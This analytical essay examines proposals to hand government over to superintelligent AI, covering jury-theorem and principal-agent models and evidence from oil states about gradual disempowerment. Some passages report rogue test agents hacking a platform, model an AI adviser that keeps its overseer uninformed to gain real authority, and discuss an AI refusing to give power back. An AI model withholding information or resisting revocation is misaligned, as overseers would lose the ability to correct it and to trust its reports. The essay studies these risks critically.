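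Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, calls the fourth vision "Night Watchman". Political philosophers use that phrase for a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. An AI that kept to this role would let people choose most of their own goals. But somebody has to decide what counts as fraud, and an AI strong enough to stop every human faction could also stop people from dismissing it.

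In the last vision, "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) understands Alexander to favour this vision. People would steer the future only beforehand, by deciding whether to trust the AI. Afterwards they would have whatever influence it chose to leave them, which might be a lot if it thought self-government was good for them.

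### The silent consensus

Many people in the AI industry expect a handover but do not want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of what its critics call handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so her figure is an impression from conversations.

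Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, named this expectation in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his personal view. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any rival that keeps people involved. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines more than those of people, even if nobody believes that AI ought to rule.

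Ball shares some of Alexander's fears. In *These Parchment Barriers* he warns that rulers may soon be able to do without the cooperation of soldiers and taxpayers. But he rejects the idea that people must give up their primacy. In an October lecture at Harvard, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who expect AI to sideline humans have overestimated how fast it will happen. If they had known five or ten years ago what today's systems could do, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about timing but weaker evidence about the company in his example, because the pressure he describes begins only when AI does better without people than with them. Ball conceded that if autonomous companies started beating human ones, "many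 foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

Ball and Alexander are mostly arguing about different things. Ball argues that a handover is avoidable, but that does not show it would be bad, and Alexander's case does not depend on its being inevitable. To answer Alexander, Ball needs a reason to prefer human rule even where AI would govern better. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his reason was that people built civilisation, so AI systems may join the conversation but it remains a human one. Ball calls this attitude "human chauvinism". The article objects that he values human activity merely for being human. It suggests that his positive vision, of people using AI to become "a man expanded", amounts to people knowing more, and argues for using AI to help them become more virtuous instead.

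The criticism has some force, because human chauvinism resembles the nationalism that Alexander blames for resistance to a handover, and it offers little to someone who would rather have good hospitals than human ministers. But replacing it with virtue is risky, because citizens disagree about what virtue is, and if their claim to rule rested on it, a more virtuous AI would have a better claim.

Successionists go much further than the people Ball criticises. Teslo quotes Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay *The Silicon Man* proposes that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Teslo also quotes Elon Musk, who called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because AI progress is painful to think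 about, and that people find relief in seeing their own replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This does not show that the ideas are false, but an engineer who concludes that nobody can stop superintelligence could find the same relief, which is a reason to ask him for his evidence.

### Consent

Teslo objects that even if a handover goes well, people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She does not see when most of humanity would have agreed to this. She finds few concrete accounts of how a handover would work, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Zhou writes "I do not consent" to put his own refusal on record.

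This objection is weaker against some of Alexander's visions than others. Americans who elected Claude 10 would have consented to it about as much as they consent to any president. The objection is stronger against the godlike AI, which would govern every country and every later generation. Even a unanimous vote today could not give consent on behalf of people born in 2100, who would have no vote to undo it. And if the engineer Teslo met is right that the likely alternative is death, people might agree to a handover the way they agree to emergency surgery, so their agreement would be little evidence that they wanted it.

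### The lack of another plan

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes a handover, but thinks its critics offer no stable alternative. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligent AI would either collapse or involve something worse. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better solution, so they speak vaguely of democracy and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs.

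One alternative he considers comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, while aligned systems keep far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world. He does not think this will happen on the current path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. Parekh hopes instead for billions of AIs working for eight billion people. Alexander objects that even if everyone owned an equal share of the economy's AIs, the army's AIs would still have to take orders from someone.

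Mowshowitz shows that the known alternatives are incomplete, but he does not show that no stable one exists. His own exception, refraining from building superintelligence, may not be stable either, because it works only if every capable company and government refrains, possibly for decades. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations end up speeding up AI's arrival whatever their original goal was. Still, people can end a pause if it turns out to be a mistake, but they might not be able to take back decisions they had handed to an AI.

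More modestly, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated, so that governments can see a handover coming. Such reports would be useful under any of these plans.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November the argument became a public quarrel between AI companies. Meta's Alexandr Wang said he opposed a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made remarks in interviews that one commentator took to be veiled jabs at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that leaders of the AI industry objected to an opinion it described as common among Anthropic's staff, that people ought to give up some "decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this would be a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Axios also described an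 old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei replied that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said his essays had constantly argued that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Mowshowitz checked this against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent.

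The report and the denial can both be true, because Axios described a view common among Anthropic's staff about some decisions, while Amodei denied that he personally wanted to give up free will. The evidence for the report is weak, since its sources are anonymous and Mowshowitz says that "top AI executives" here largely means OpenAI, a competitor. The slide adds little evidence. The newsletter Obsolete quotes it as a question from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, about the company's vision for the coming years, with the line about utopia in brackets, and Mowshowitz doubts that the slide received full corporate approval.

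But the claim has some basis. Parekh cites a 2025 interview in listing another co-founder, Tom Brown, as someone who expects a "handoff". He also notes that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the closest picture of a good future. In those books people live in comfort and great personal freedom while superintelligent Minds make the major decisions.

Part of the disagreement is about what "decision-making power" means. Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable because AIs already make decisions whenever he has Claude write software for him. Someone who automates a task like that can reject the result, but governing means making decisions that bind other people, who cannot simply reject them. A person can consistently favour automating tasks and oppose letting AI govern, and Amodei's statement is compatible with that position. However, gradual disempowerment can lead from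 automating tasks to AI governing.

Amodei has described AI as a general substitute for human labour. Obsolete, a newsletter, argues that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such a thing. Nobody has voted on that, and the objection applies to every company in the quarrel. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into the constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that a group of democracies might jointly oversee the technology, and that arranging this would take years. Yet he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon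 as next year, and if both timelines are right, it will be in use before democratic control of it exists.

An AI company could reply that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, and that it supports public rules for everyone. It may well be sincere, but Ball's example shows why a seller's promise of human control is hard to believe. Customers who remove people from decisions gain an edge over those who don't, and the seller earns more as they delegate more. OpenAI and Meta have the same incentives as Anthropic, so their statements against a handover deserve the same caution. A company's promise of human control becomes credible when somebody outside the company can enforce it.

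### Verifying alignment

Alexander expects readers to resist his story about Claude 10 by supposing the AI will turn out to be evil, and he asks whether they must be so cynical. It is fair for a thought experiment to assume the AI is good, because this shows what people would still object to if they could trust it completely. But real voters would not have that guarantee, and Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

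Zhou argues that no AI could be "fully" aligned with humanity, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. Nobody has a single will that a machine could carry out, and any permanent settlement would create permanent losers. This is a good reason to doubt full alignment, but it does not rule out an AI that treats a divided public more fairly than today's politicians do, which is all a President Claude would need to do.

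The longer an AI is going to rule, the more proof people should demand that it is trustworthy. Alexander points out that defenders of freedom must win every time, because a would-be dictator has to win only once. The same reasoning applies to an AI ruler. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of that happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. Alexander could answer that human government is no safer, since he thinks that fifty more years of political decline at the recent speed would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. But that is a guess about human politics, and he compares it with an AI that he has assumed to be perfect.

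Today's AI systems are far from being as trustworthy as this argument assumes. In July, according to The Harvard Crimson, hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of the AI development platform Hugging Face. A company that cannot contain its agents during a test is in no position to certify one as fit to govern. Later systems may be more reliable, and methods of checking them may improve.

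### Taking power back

People could accept weaker proof of alignment if they could reverse a handover that went badly. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times column, Ezra Klein assumes that they could not. He describes a bargain in which people permanently give up control in exchange for much of what they have ever fought for.

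President Claude would at least face re-election, but the army loyal to democracy is a harder case. If officials can change what the AI soldiers are loyal to, a would-be tyrant can try to change it too. If nobody can, the public is stuck with any mistake in the original design. Designers could try making the army's instructions difficult but possible to amend, as constitutions are. Alexander doubted that voters would use their keys to approve every military order, but using them once a decade to approve an amendment seems far more practical.

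People need the power to revoke a handover mainly in case the AI's alignment fails. A supporter of handover might say that an aligned AI would return power whenever people asked for it, and Zhou half hopes that a machine would do this if enough people write down now that they want to keep control. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to return power, so revocation must depend on something other than the AI's goodwill, such as physical control of its computers and enough trained people to run essential services without it.

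### The value of self-rule

Even if people could verify the AI's alignment and take power back, they would still have to decide whether governing themselves was worth having a worse government. Klein tests this by asking Americans to imagine a button that would make China overwhelmingly the strongest country in the world. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and little need to work. Anyone who hesitates to press it evidently wants something besides prosperity. But some of that hesitation must come from distrust of a foreign government with its own interests. An aligned AI would have no such interests, so the example probably exaggerates how much people value control for its own sake.

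Bad government also harms people, and Alexander asks readers to mourn those who died or stayed poor because their politicians were not better. Someone who prefers human rule however much harm it does is asking other people to suffer much of that harm. Even Obsolete, which argues that people should reject the "god in a box", concedes that leaving humans in charge might one day feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

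Zhou argues that the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, and that a future in which machines solve every problem would not do so. This is plausible up to a point, since people learn judgement partly by making decisions that have consequences. It supports leaving them many real decisions, though perhaps not those where a mistake would kill thousands.

A better argument for self-rule starts from Alexander's own premise that the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals. Many people want to take part in government, and on this premise the state has to count that goal too. An AI that governed superbly but gave them no part in it would fail them by the liberal standard meant to justify its rule. How strongly people hold this goal, and what they would give up for it, are empirical questions, and the answers surely vary from person to person. Obsolete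 usefully distinguishes individuals who hand over particular decisions from a small group that permanently hands over everyone's. Someone who does not care about politics can already choose not to vote without taking away her neighbour's vote.

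## Formal models: when deference pays and what it does to control

A citizen who stops deciding for herself also affects how well everyone else decides, because her vote carries information about which option is better. Two branches of mathematics help show how much this matters. One covers how a group should weigh the opinions of members who differ in ability, and the other covers what happens to a boss whose subordinate knows more than she does. Both are older than today's AI, but the expert or the subordinate could easily be an AI.

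### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct option with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is less likely to do so, and the probability approaches zero. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the example of 13 voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time and whose majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

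A majority vote needs far more voters to be reliable when each voter does barely better than a coin toss. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, a simple majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 74 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent takes roughly 13,500 voters.

Suppose an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time joins the 1,001 voters. Giving it one vote like everybody else would waste most of what it knows. A correct outcome is most likely when each voter gets a weight proportional to ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right (Shapley and Grofman 1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*).

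The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. If both options start equally likely, a vote from the AI, which is right 99 per cent of the time, moves the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the option it chose. A vote from someone who is right 51 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. When votes are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, so the logarithms of those effects add, and a weighted vote does this addition.

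Shapley and Grofman illustrate the rule with a group of five, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. One of the better members deciding alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, and a simple majority 87.7 per cent. The weighted vote reaches 92.7 per cent, because it follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. (The weights in their paper are base-10 logarithms mislabelled as natural ones, which is harmless because only the ratios matter.)

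In the larger example, the AI has a weight of 4.60 and each voter 0.04. The voters overrule the AI only if those who disagree with it outnumber those who agree by at least 115. A parliament of 100 such voters could never overrule the AI, even unanimously. The 1,001 voters could, but would do so less than once in 30,000 decisions, and would then be right only slightly more often than wrong. Where the AI really is this much better, the model strongly supports deferring to it.

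The result is very sensitive to the numbers, though. If each voter were right 60 per cent of the time, a net majority of 12 would overrule the AI. And the weights are optimal only if they reflect people's true competence, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states. If the AI were right only 70 per cent of the time, it should count for about 21 voters who are right 51 per cent of the time, instead of 115.

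Someone therefore has to measure how good the AI is. Grofman and colleagues describe how to do this without an answer key, by counting how often each member of a group agrees with the majority. This works because a majority of independent, fairly competent people is usually right.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Suppose that all 1,001 voters ask the AI and vote as it advises. The majority is now right 99 per cent of the time instead of 74, but the 1,001 votes contain only one opinion. As *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* explains, in this extreme case the majority is right exactly as often as the signal that everyone shares, however many people vote, and no single voter has any influence on the result.

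The voters have also lost their independent check on the AI. Its answer would match the majority's every time, whether it was 99 per cent accurate or 60, so they could no longer tell from the vote if the AI had become less accurate.

A large electorate can lose this check even if only a minority of voters copy the AI. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem about voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time and each voter has a 20 per cent chance of copying the leader, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, however large the group. The copied votes form a bloc of about 20 per cent of the electorate. The other 80 per cent split about 60 to 40 in favour of the right answer, which gives it a lead of only 16 per cent of the electorate, so the copied votes decide the result.

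The same arithmetic applies to a country with millions of voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. The right answer leads by about 2 per cent of the electorate, so if slightly more than 2 per cent of voters copy the AI, the AI's opinion decides the vote. According to the theorem, so large an electorate would be almost certain to be right without the AI, so copying would lower the electorate's accuracy to the AI's 99 per cent.

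Real electorates are far from infallible. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out that a secret ballot does not make votes statistically independent, because voters rely on the same news, witnesses and ways of thinking. In the more realistic theorem they propose, a very large group is right about as often as the shared evidence supports the right answer. If the evidence misleads people on one question in ten, such a group is right about 90 per cent of the time, and an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time would be a real improvement. But an AI that learned from the same evidence might make the same mistakes.

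Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose opinions depend on each other as a bloc, and weighting the bloc by how often it is right. Everyone who votes as the AI advises would together count as a single voter with a weight of 4.60. A national election could not apply this rule, because ballots don't record where people got their opinions, but a committee could if it knew which of its advisers had used the same system.

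Consulting several AI systems might restore some independence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61 per cent of cases, so some disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel.

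Unanimous advice can be less reassuring than it looks, because the user cannot tell from the agreement alone whether the advisers make their mistakes independently. Five advisers who are each wrong on one question in ten would all be wrong once in 100,000 questions if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they always made the same mistakes, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

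### Diversity and ability

Landemore's argument that diverse groups can outperform experts draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled people taking turns to improve a solution instead of voting on it. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) criticises this use but gives a small example of how the theorem works.

Suppose there are four possible energy plans, A, B, C and D, from worst to best. One planner can improve A to B and C to D, but is stuck at B. A second planner can only improve B to C. The first planner does better on average if the starting plan is chosen at random. But a team of copies of the first planner that starts at A will stop at B, while the two different planners together will get from A to B to C to D.

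Hong and Page's general result is that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. According to Romaniega, Landemore uses this result to argue that greater cognitive diversity improves democratic decisions.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is much simpler than it appears, and others have defended it, mainly over the role of computer simulations. Romaniega argues that the theorem's assumptions lead almost directly to its conclusion. It assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse and that somebody in the pool can improve every imperfect solution. It also assumes unlimited copies of each person, so the team of top performers consists of copies of the single best one. When Romaniega replaces such assumptions with ones he considers more realistic, ability beats diversity. He does not deny that diversity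 matters, but he thinks that Landemore's related argument about the value of large numbers would, if properly applied, support a form of epistocracy.

A team of identical copies is a strange way to model people but a good way to model AI. A ministry that runs 10,000 instances of one model has built the team that stops at B, and it would benefit from another planner, human or machine, that gets stuck in different places. This is a reason to keep people involved only as long as they can see improvements that the AI misses. The theorem assumes that every problem solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, and a superintelligence that always found it would not need a partner.

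### The assumption that a correct answer exists

All of these models assume that one option is correct, regardless of who votes or how. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. They think the theorems can apply to moral questions as well as factual ones, because there may be moral facts, and a moral standard that a society had already settled on would be enough to make an option correct. They see a bigger problem in political questions that leave unclear what would count as a correct answer.

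Asking whether to flood the valley, for example, might mean asking which choice would produce the cheapest electricity, which would satisfy the most people, or which would be fair to the residents. An AI might be right 99 per cent of the time about the cost of electricity, but there would be no agreed value of p for its judgments about fairness to put into the weighting rule.

Shapley and Grofman suggest that where there is no correct answer, "correct" could mean whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. An AI that was right 99 per cent of the time would then be very good at predicting that vote, but Revel and Pénigaud's argument implies that predicting what people would choose does not make the choice for them.

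The basic theorem also treats both possible mistakes as equally bad. Shapley and Grofman note that a group reluctant to change something, such as its constitution, should require more than an ordinary weighted majority to do so. The same reasoning would apply to giving an AI powers that people could not take back.

### Aghion and Tirole on authority

The jury theorem takes the two options as given, but in a ministry someone has to draft them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. The distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which models how someone can hold the right to decide without controlling the decision.

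In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Here the principal can be a minister and the agent can be an AI. All the projects look alike at first, and some would be so harmful that the minister would rather do nothing than pick at random.

The minister can study the projects herself. She finds out which is best with probability E, and raising E costs her time and effort. The AI finds out with probability e. There are then three possible outcomes:

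1. If the minister is informed, she chooses her favourite project, which is worth B to her.
2. If only the AI is informed, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. She approves it, because she has nothing better to go on.
3. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The number α measures how far their interests agree, and equals 1 if they agree completely. The minister's expected payoff is therefore

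EB + (1 − E)eαB − (the cost of E).

Aghion and Tirole leave the cost general, but the arithmetic is simple if B is 1 and the cost is E²/2. Raising E slightly then gains her 1 − αe per unit, because she gets her favourite project instead of what she could expect from relying on the AI. It costs her E per unit. She stops where the two are equal, at

E = 1 − αe.

Substituting this into the formula gives the minister a payoff of (1 + (αe)²)/2. So as the AI gets better and its interests agree more with hers, she studies less and is better off.

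| Situation | e | α | Minister's effort E | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Stronger AI | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Stronger AI, trusted too much | 0.99 | 0.5, but she believes 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Stronger AI, trusted as much as it deserves | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

When the AI improves, the minister's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.90. But the share of cases in which she makes her own informed choice falls from 55 per cent to 11, and the share in which the AI's recommendation determines the outcome rises from 23 per cent to 88. She has less control, even though she made no mistake and her legal powers have not changed.

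Her low effort becomes a problem if she is wrong about α, the degree to which her interests and the AI's agree. If α is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.9, she gets 0.54 when she expects 0.90. More study might show her that the AI is recommending projects she would not choose, but her belief about α gives her no reason to study more. In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal's gain is a verifiable profit, so a company might notice the shortfall in its accounts, but a minister would have no such figure for her energy plan.

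### The value of the right to overrule

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also decides how hard to work, and he studies the options harder if he is less likely to be overruled. This is one of their main reasons for sometimes giving a subordinate the formal right to decide. The example above holds e fixed because what an AI knows probably depends more on its training and computing power than on whether it expects to be overruled. If so, this argument for giving up formal authority does not apply to AI.

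The minister's right to overrule the AI looks least valuable when she trusts the AI. With the stronger AI and an α of 0.9, the right is worth only about 0.006 to her, so she might think she would lose little by giving it up. But if her trust is misplaced and α is really 0.5, the right is worth about 0.05 even if she never discovers her mistake, and about 0.13 if she does.

Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the agent acts first and the principal can stop the project later, but loses something by doing so. She therefore intervenes only when she expects to gain more than she loses. Their political example is impeachment. A legislature can use it to take power back from a president, but would lose too much by using it over small disagreements. In the energy example, parliament would tolerate larger mistakes as more of the gas plants were demolished.

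A subordinate also gains real authority, without any change in formal authority, when the superior is overworked or must decide quickly. A minister with too many proposals to read, or too little time to read them, will approve more of them without knowing whether they are good. AI could easily make this worse by producing proposals faster than her staff can study them.

Worryingly, the model also implies that an agent who knows more has more reason to withhold information from the principal. Suppose the agent would get a share β of his maximum benefit if the principal chose her own favourite project. He gains from helping her to become informed only if β is greater than e, the probability that he is informed himself. If β is 0.9, an agent who is informed half the time will help her, but one who is informed 99 per cent of the time does better by keeping her uninformed. The same applies to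 an AI and the people it advises, but only if the AI, or the company behind it, has something of its own to gain.

### What the authority model leaves out

The minister in the model can go back to studying projects at any time, at the same cost as before. In a real ministry, the analysts may have left by then. If the cost of learning about the projects has doubled by the time she discovers that α is 0.5, her optimal effort is 0.25, instead of the 0.51 in the last row of the table.

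The model also has only one principal. A government acts for millions of people, and the AI's goals may agree closely with those of households that want cheap electricity but hardly at all with those of the farmer in the valley. No single α could describe both. The officials who check the AI's work also have their own interests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose whether to delegate a task and how carefully to verify the result, and finds that what benefits the worker can differ from what the institution needs. For example, an official can save an afternoon by approving a plan unread, but the public suffers the consequences of any mistake in it.

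Aghion and Tirole fix α in advance, but they note that a principal could raise it in practice, for example through recruitment, training or rules. For an AI, this would mean work on alignment. But in the model, a minister who learns that the AI has become better aligned studies even less, so she loses more control, although losing it is less dangerous.

The model also assumes that the minister does not care about deciding for its own sake. If she did, and each informed choice of her own were worth an extra v to her, she would raise her effort to 1 − αe + v, up to a maximum of 1. A better AI still could not make her worse off as long as she judged it correctly, because she could always ignore it and study the question herself. Competition would take that option away from the managers in Dean Ball's imagined company.

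## Historical comparison: states that did not need their citizens, and experts under political control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister can always overrule her adviser if she is willing to study the options herself. Citizens have similar power over their governments, because a government can do little if nobody will work for it, pay taxes or obey it. Oil states provide some evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less. Ministries and central banks show how people with little expertise have controlled experts.

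### The dependence argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case that gradual disempowerment is a serious danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
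3. AI will offer a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute, and systems that need people less will serve them less.
5. Losses of influence in one system will speed up losses in the others.
6. People may end up unable to regain their influence, and in the worst case may not survive.

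The first step is compatible with wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument by a career advice organisation, points out that humanity has still become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous.

The second step is the most important. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend. If most wages disappeared, companies would have more reason to serve whoever still had money, which might be other companies run by AI. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would likewise have less reason to care whether its people were healthy and educated. People could still vote, so much depends on whether votes alone can protect them.

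The fifth step matters because people have often used their power in one system to gain power in another. In 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike, and parliament responded by giving the vote to all men over 25, though it gave extra votes to some, including graduates. The workers could not have won the vote this way if nobody had needed their labour. Losing power in one system can also weaken people's power in another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that relies on the company's taxes will hesitate to regulate it.

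This could be hard to notice as it happens. 80,000 Hours describes politicians who use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy, and companies that outcompete their rivals by automating. These politicians and companies see the results as success, so others copy them. Later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI, only for the share price to collapse because the AI had the better strategy.

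### Soldiers, taxes and officials

Dean Ball makes a similar argument about the state. He cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only opinion to support them. A state's monopoly on force has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and its revenue on people's willingness to pay. Ball thinks autonomous weapons could soon replace the soldiers, data centres could provide the revenue, and software could do much of the officials' work. Rulers would then no longer need to bargain with society as a whole, even if elections continued.

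He proposes a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest, and rules that trace any high-stakes action by an AI to a responsible person or organisation. These measures would help against a ruler who wanted to do without the public, but less against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any ruler planning it.

A difficulty for both versions is that states have needed their people for thousands of years and have usually given them very little say. Russia's serfs grew the country's food and filled its armies, but they could not vote or even leave. Being needed gives people power only if they can organise and refuse to cooperate. So the dependence argument is only that democracy would be hard to keep if refusing to cooperate no longer harmed the government. It does not explain why democracy arose where it did.

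### Governments that live on oil

A state that sells oil can raise money without taxing its people much. Such states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest historical equivalent of a state funded by data centres. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether they are less democratic than others, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997.

He rated each country from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was, then tested whether the value of its fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its rating five years later. His model accounted for the year and the country's earlier rating, income, Muslim share of the population, and membership in the OECD, a group of rich countries.

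Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Those as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP, lost about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs a lot of people and earns the state little money directly.

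Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect. If oil works by freeing governments from the need to tax people, accounting for taxes should make the effect smaller, and it did, by 17 per cent. Accounting for government spending, which can buy support, reduced it by 7 per cent, and accounting for military spending by 6 per cent. Most of the effect remains unexplained. Higher taxes went with more democracy, but the link faded within two or three years. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending.

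Oil did much less damage to democracy in countries that were already rich. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. If its income per person was $800, the model predicted a loss of 0.93 points, but at $8,000 the predicted loss was 0.16. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

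### Haber and Menaldo's reply

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that studies like this one had confused cause and effect. A country might be both undemocratic and reliant on oil because of something else in its history, such as weak institutions that kept other industries from growing. To rule this out, they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, and judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

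Ross reported in a footnote to his own article that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he ran his model with this kind of comparison.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person. The effect after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross compared each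 country with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo had.

They also objected to the count of 53 countries. Most of those countries became more democratic, but Haber and Menaldo had not compared them with countries without oil, which became more democratic much faster.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the timing is good evidence for the dependence argument, because many of these countries had oil long before their governments started to receive the money in the 1970s. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a wave of democratisation was spreading around the world at about the same time, and oil may have mainly helped existing dictators survive it.

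That would make the finding less alarming for countries that are already democratic. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. The effect isn't universal among dictatorships either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

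### From oil to AI

If AI changed only where governments got their money, the evidence from oil states would be fairly reassuring for rich democracies. Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy. But oil money can replace only taxpayers. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's regime fell. The Shah had spent heavily on his armed forces, but he still needed people to pump the oil and serve as soldiers. A government with automated oil fields and automated soldiers would not have had that weakness. The evidence from oil states therefore probably understates what AI could do to a dictatorship's subjects, and it is a poor guide to what AI could do to citizens of a democracy.

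AI income also goes to companies first, much as oil income did before the 1970s. A government that collected little of it would still need to tax ordinary people. If the government taxed AI companies heavily or nationalised them, it could share the wealth, but it would also start to resemble the post-1980 oil states that Andersen and Ross studied. Anyone who wants the state to pay everyone an income from AI should therefore also want the public to have secure control over the state before the payments begin.

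### AI representatives for people who no longer work

Aligned AI could perhaps provide that hold. Each person could have an AI representative, as in Alexander's "Parliament of Angels". It would also deal with companies for her and warn her when she was losing influence. She could live on shares in AI companies or on payments from the state. People would lose the power that comes from being needed, but they would be much better represented.

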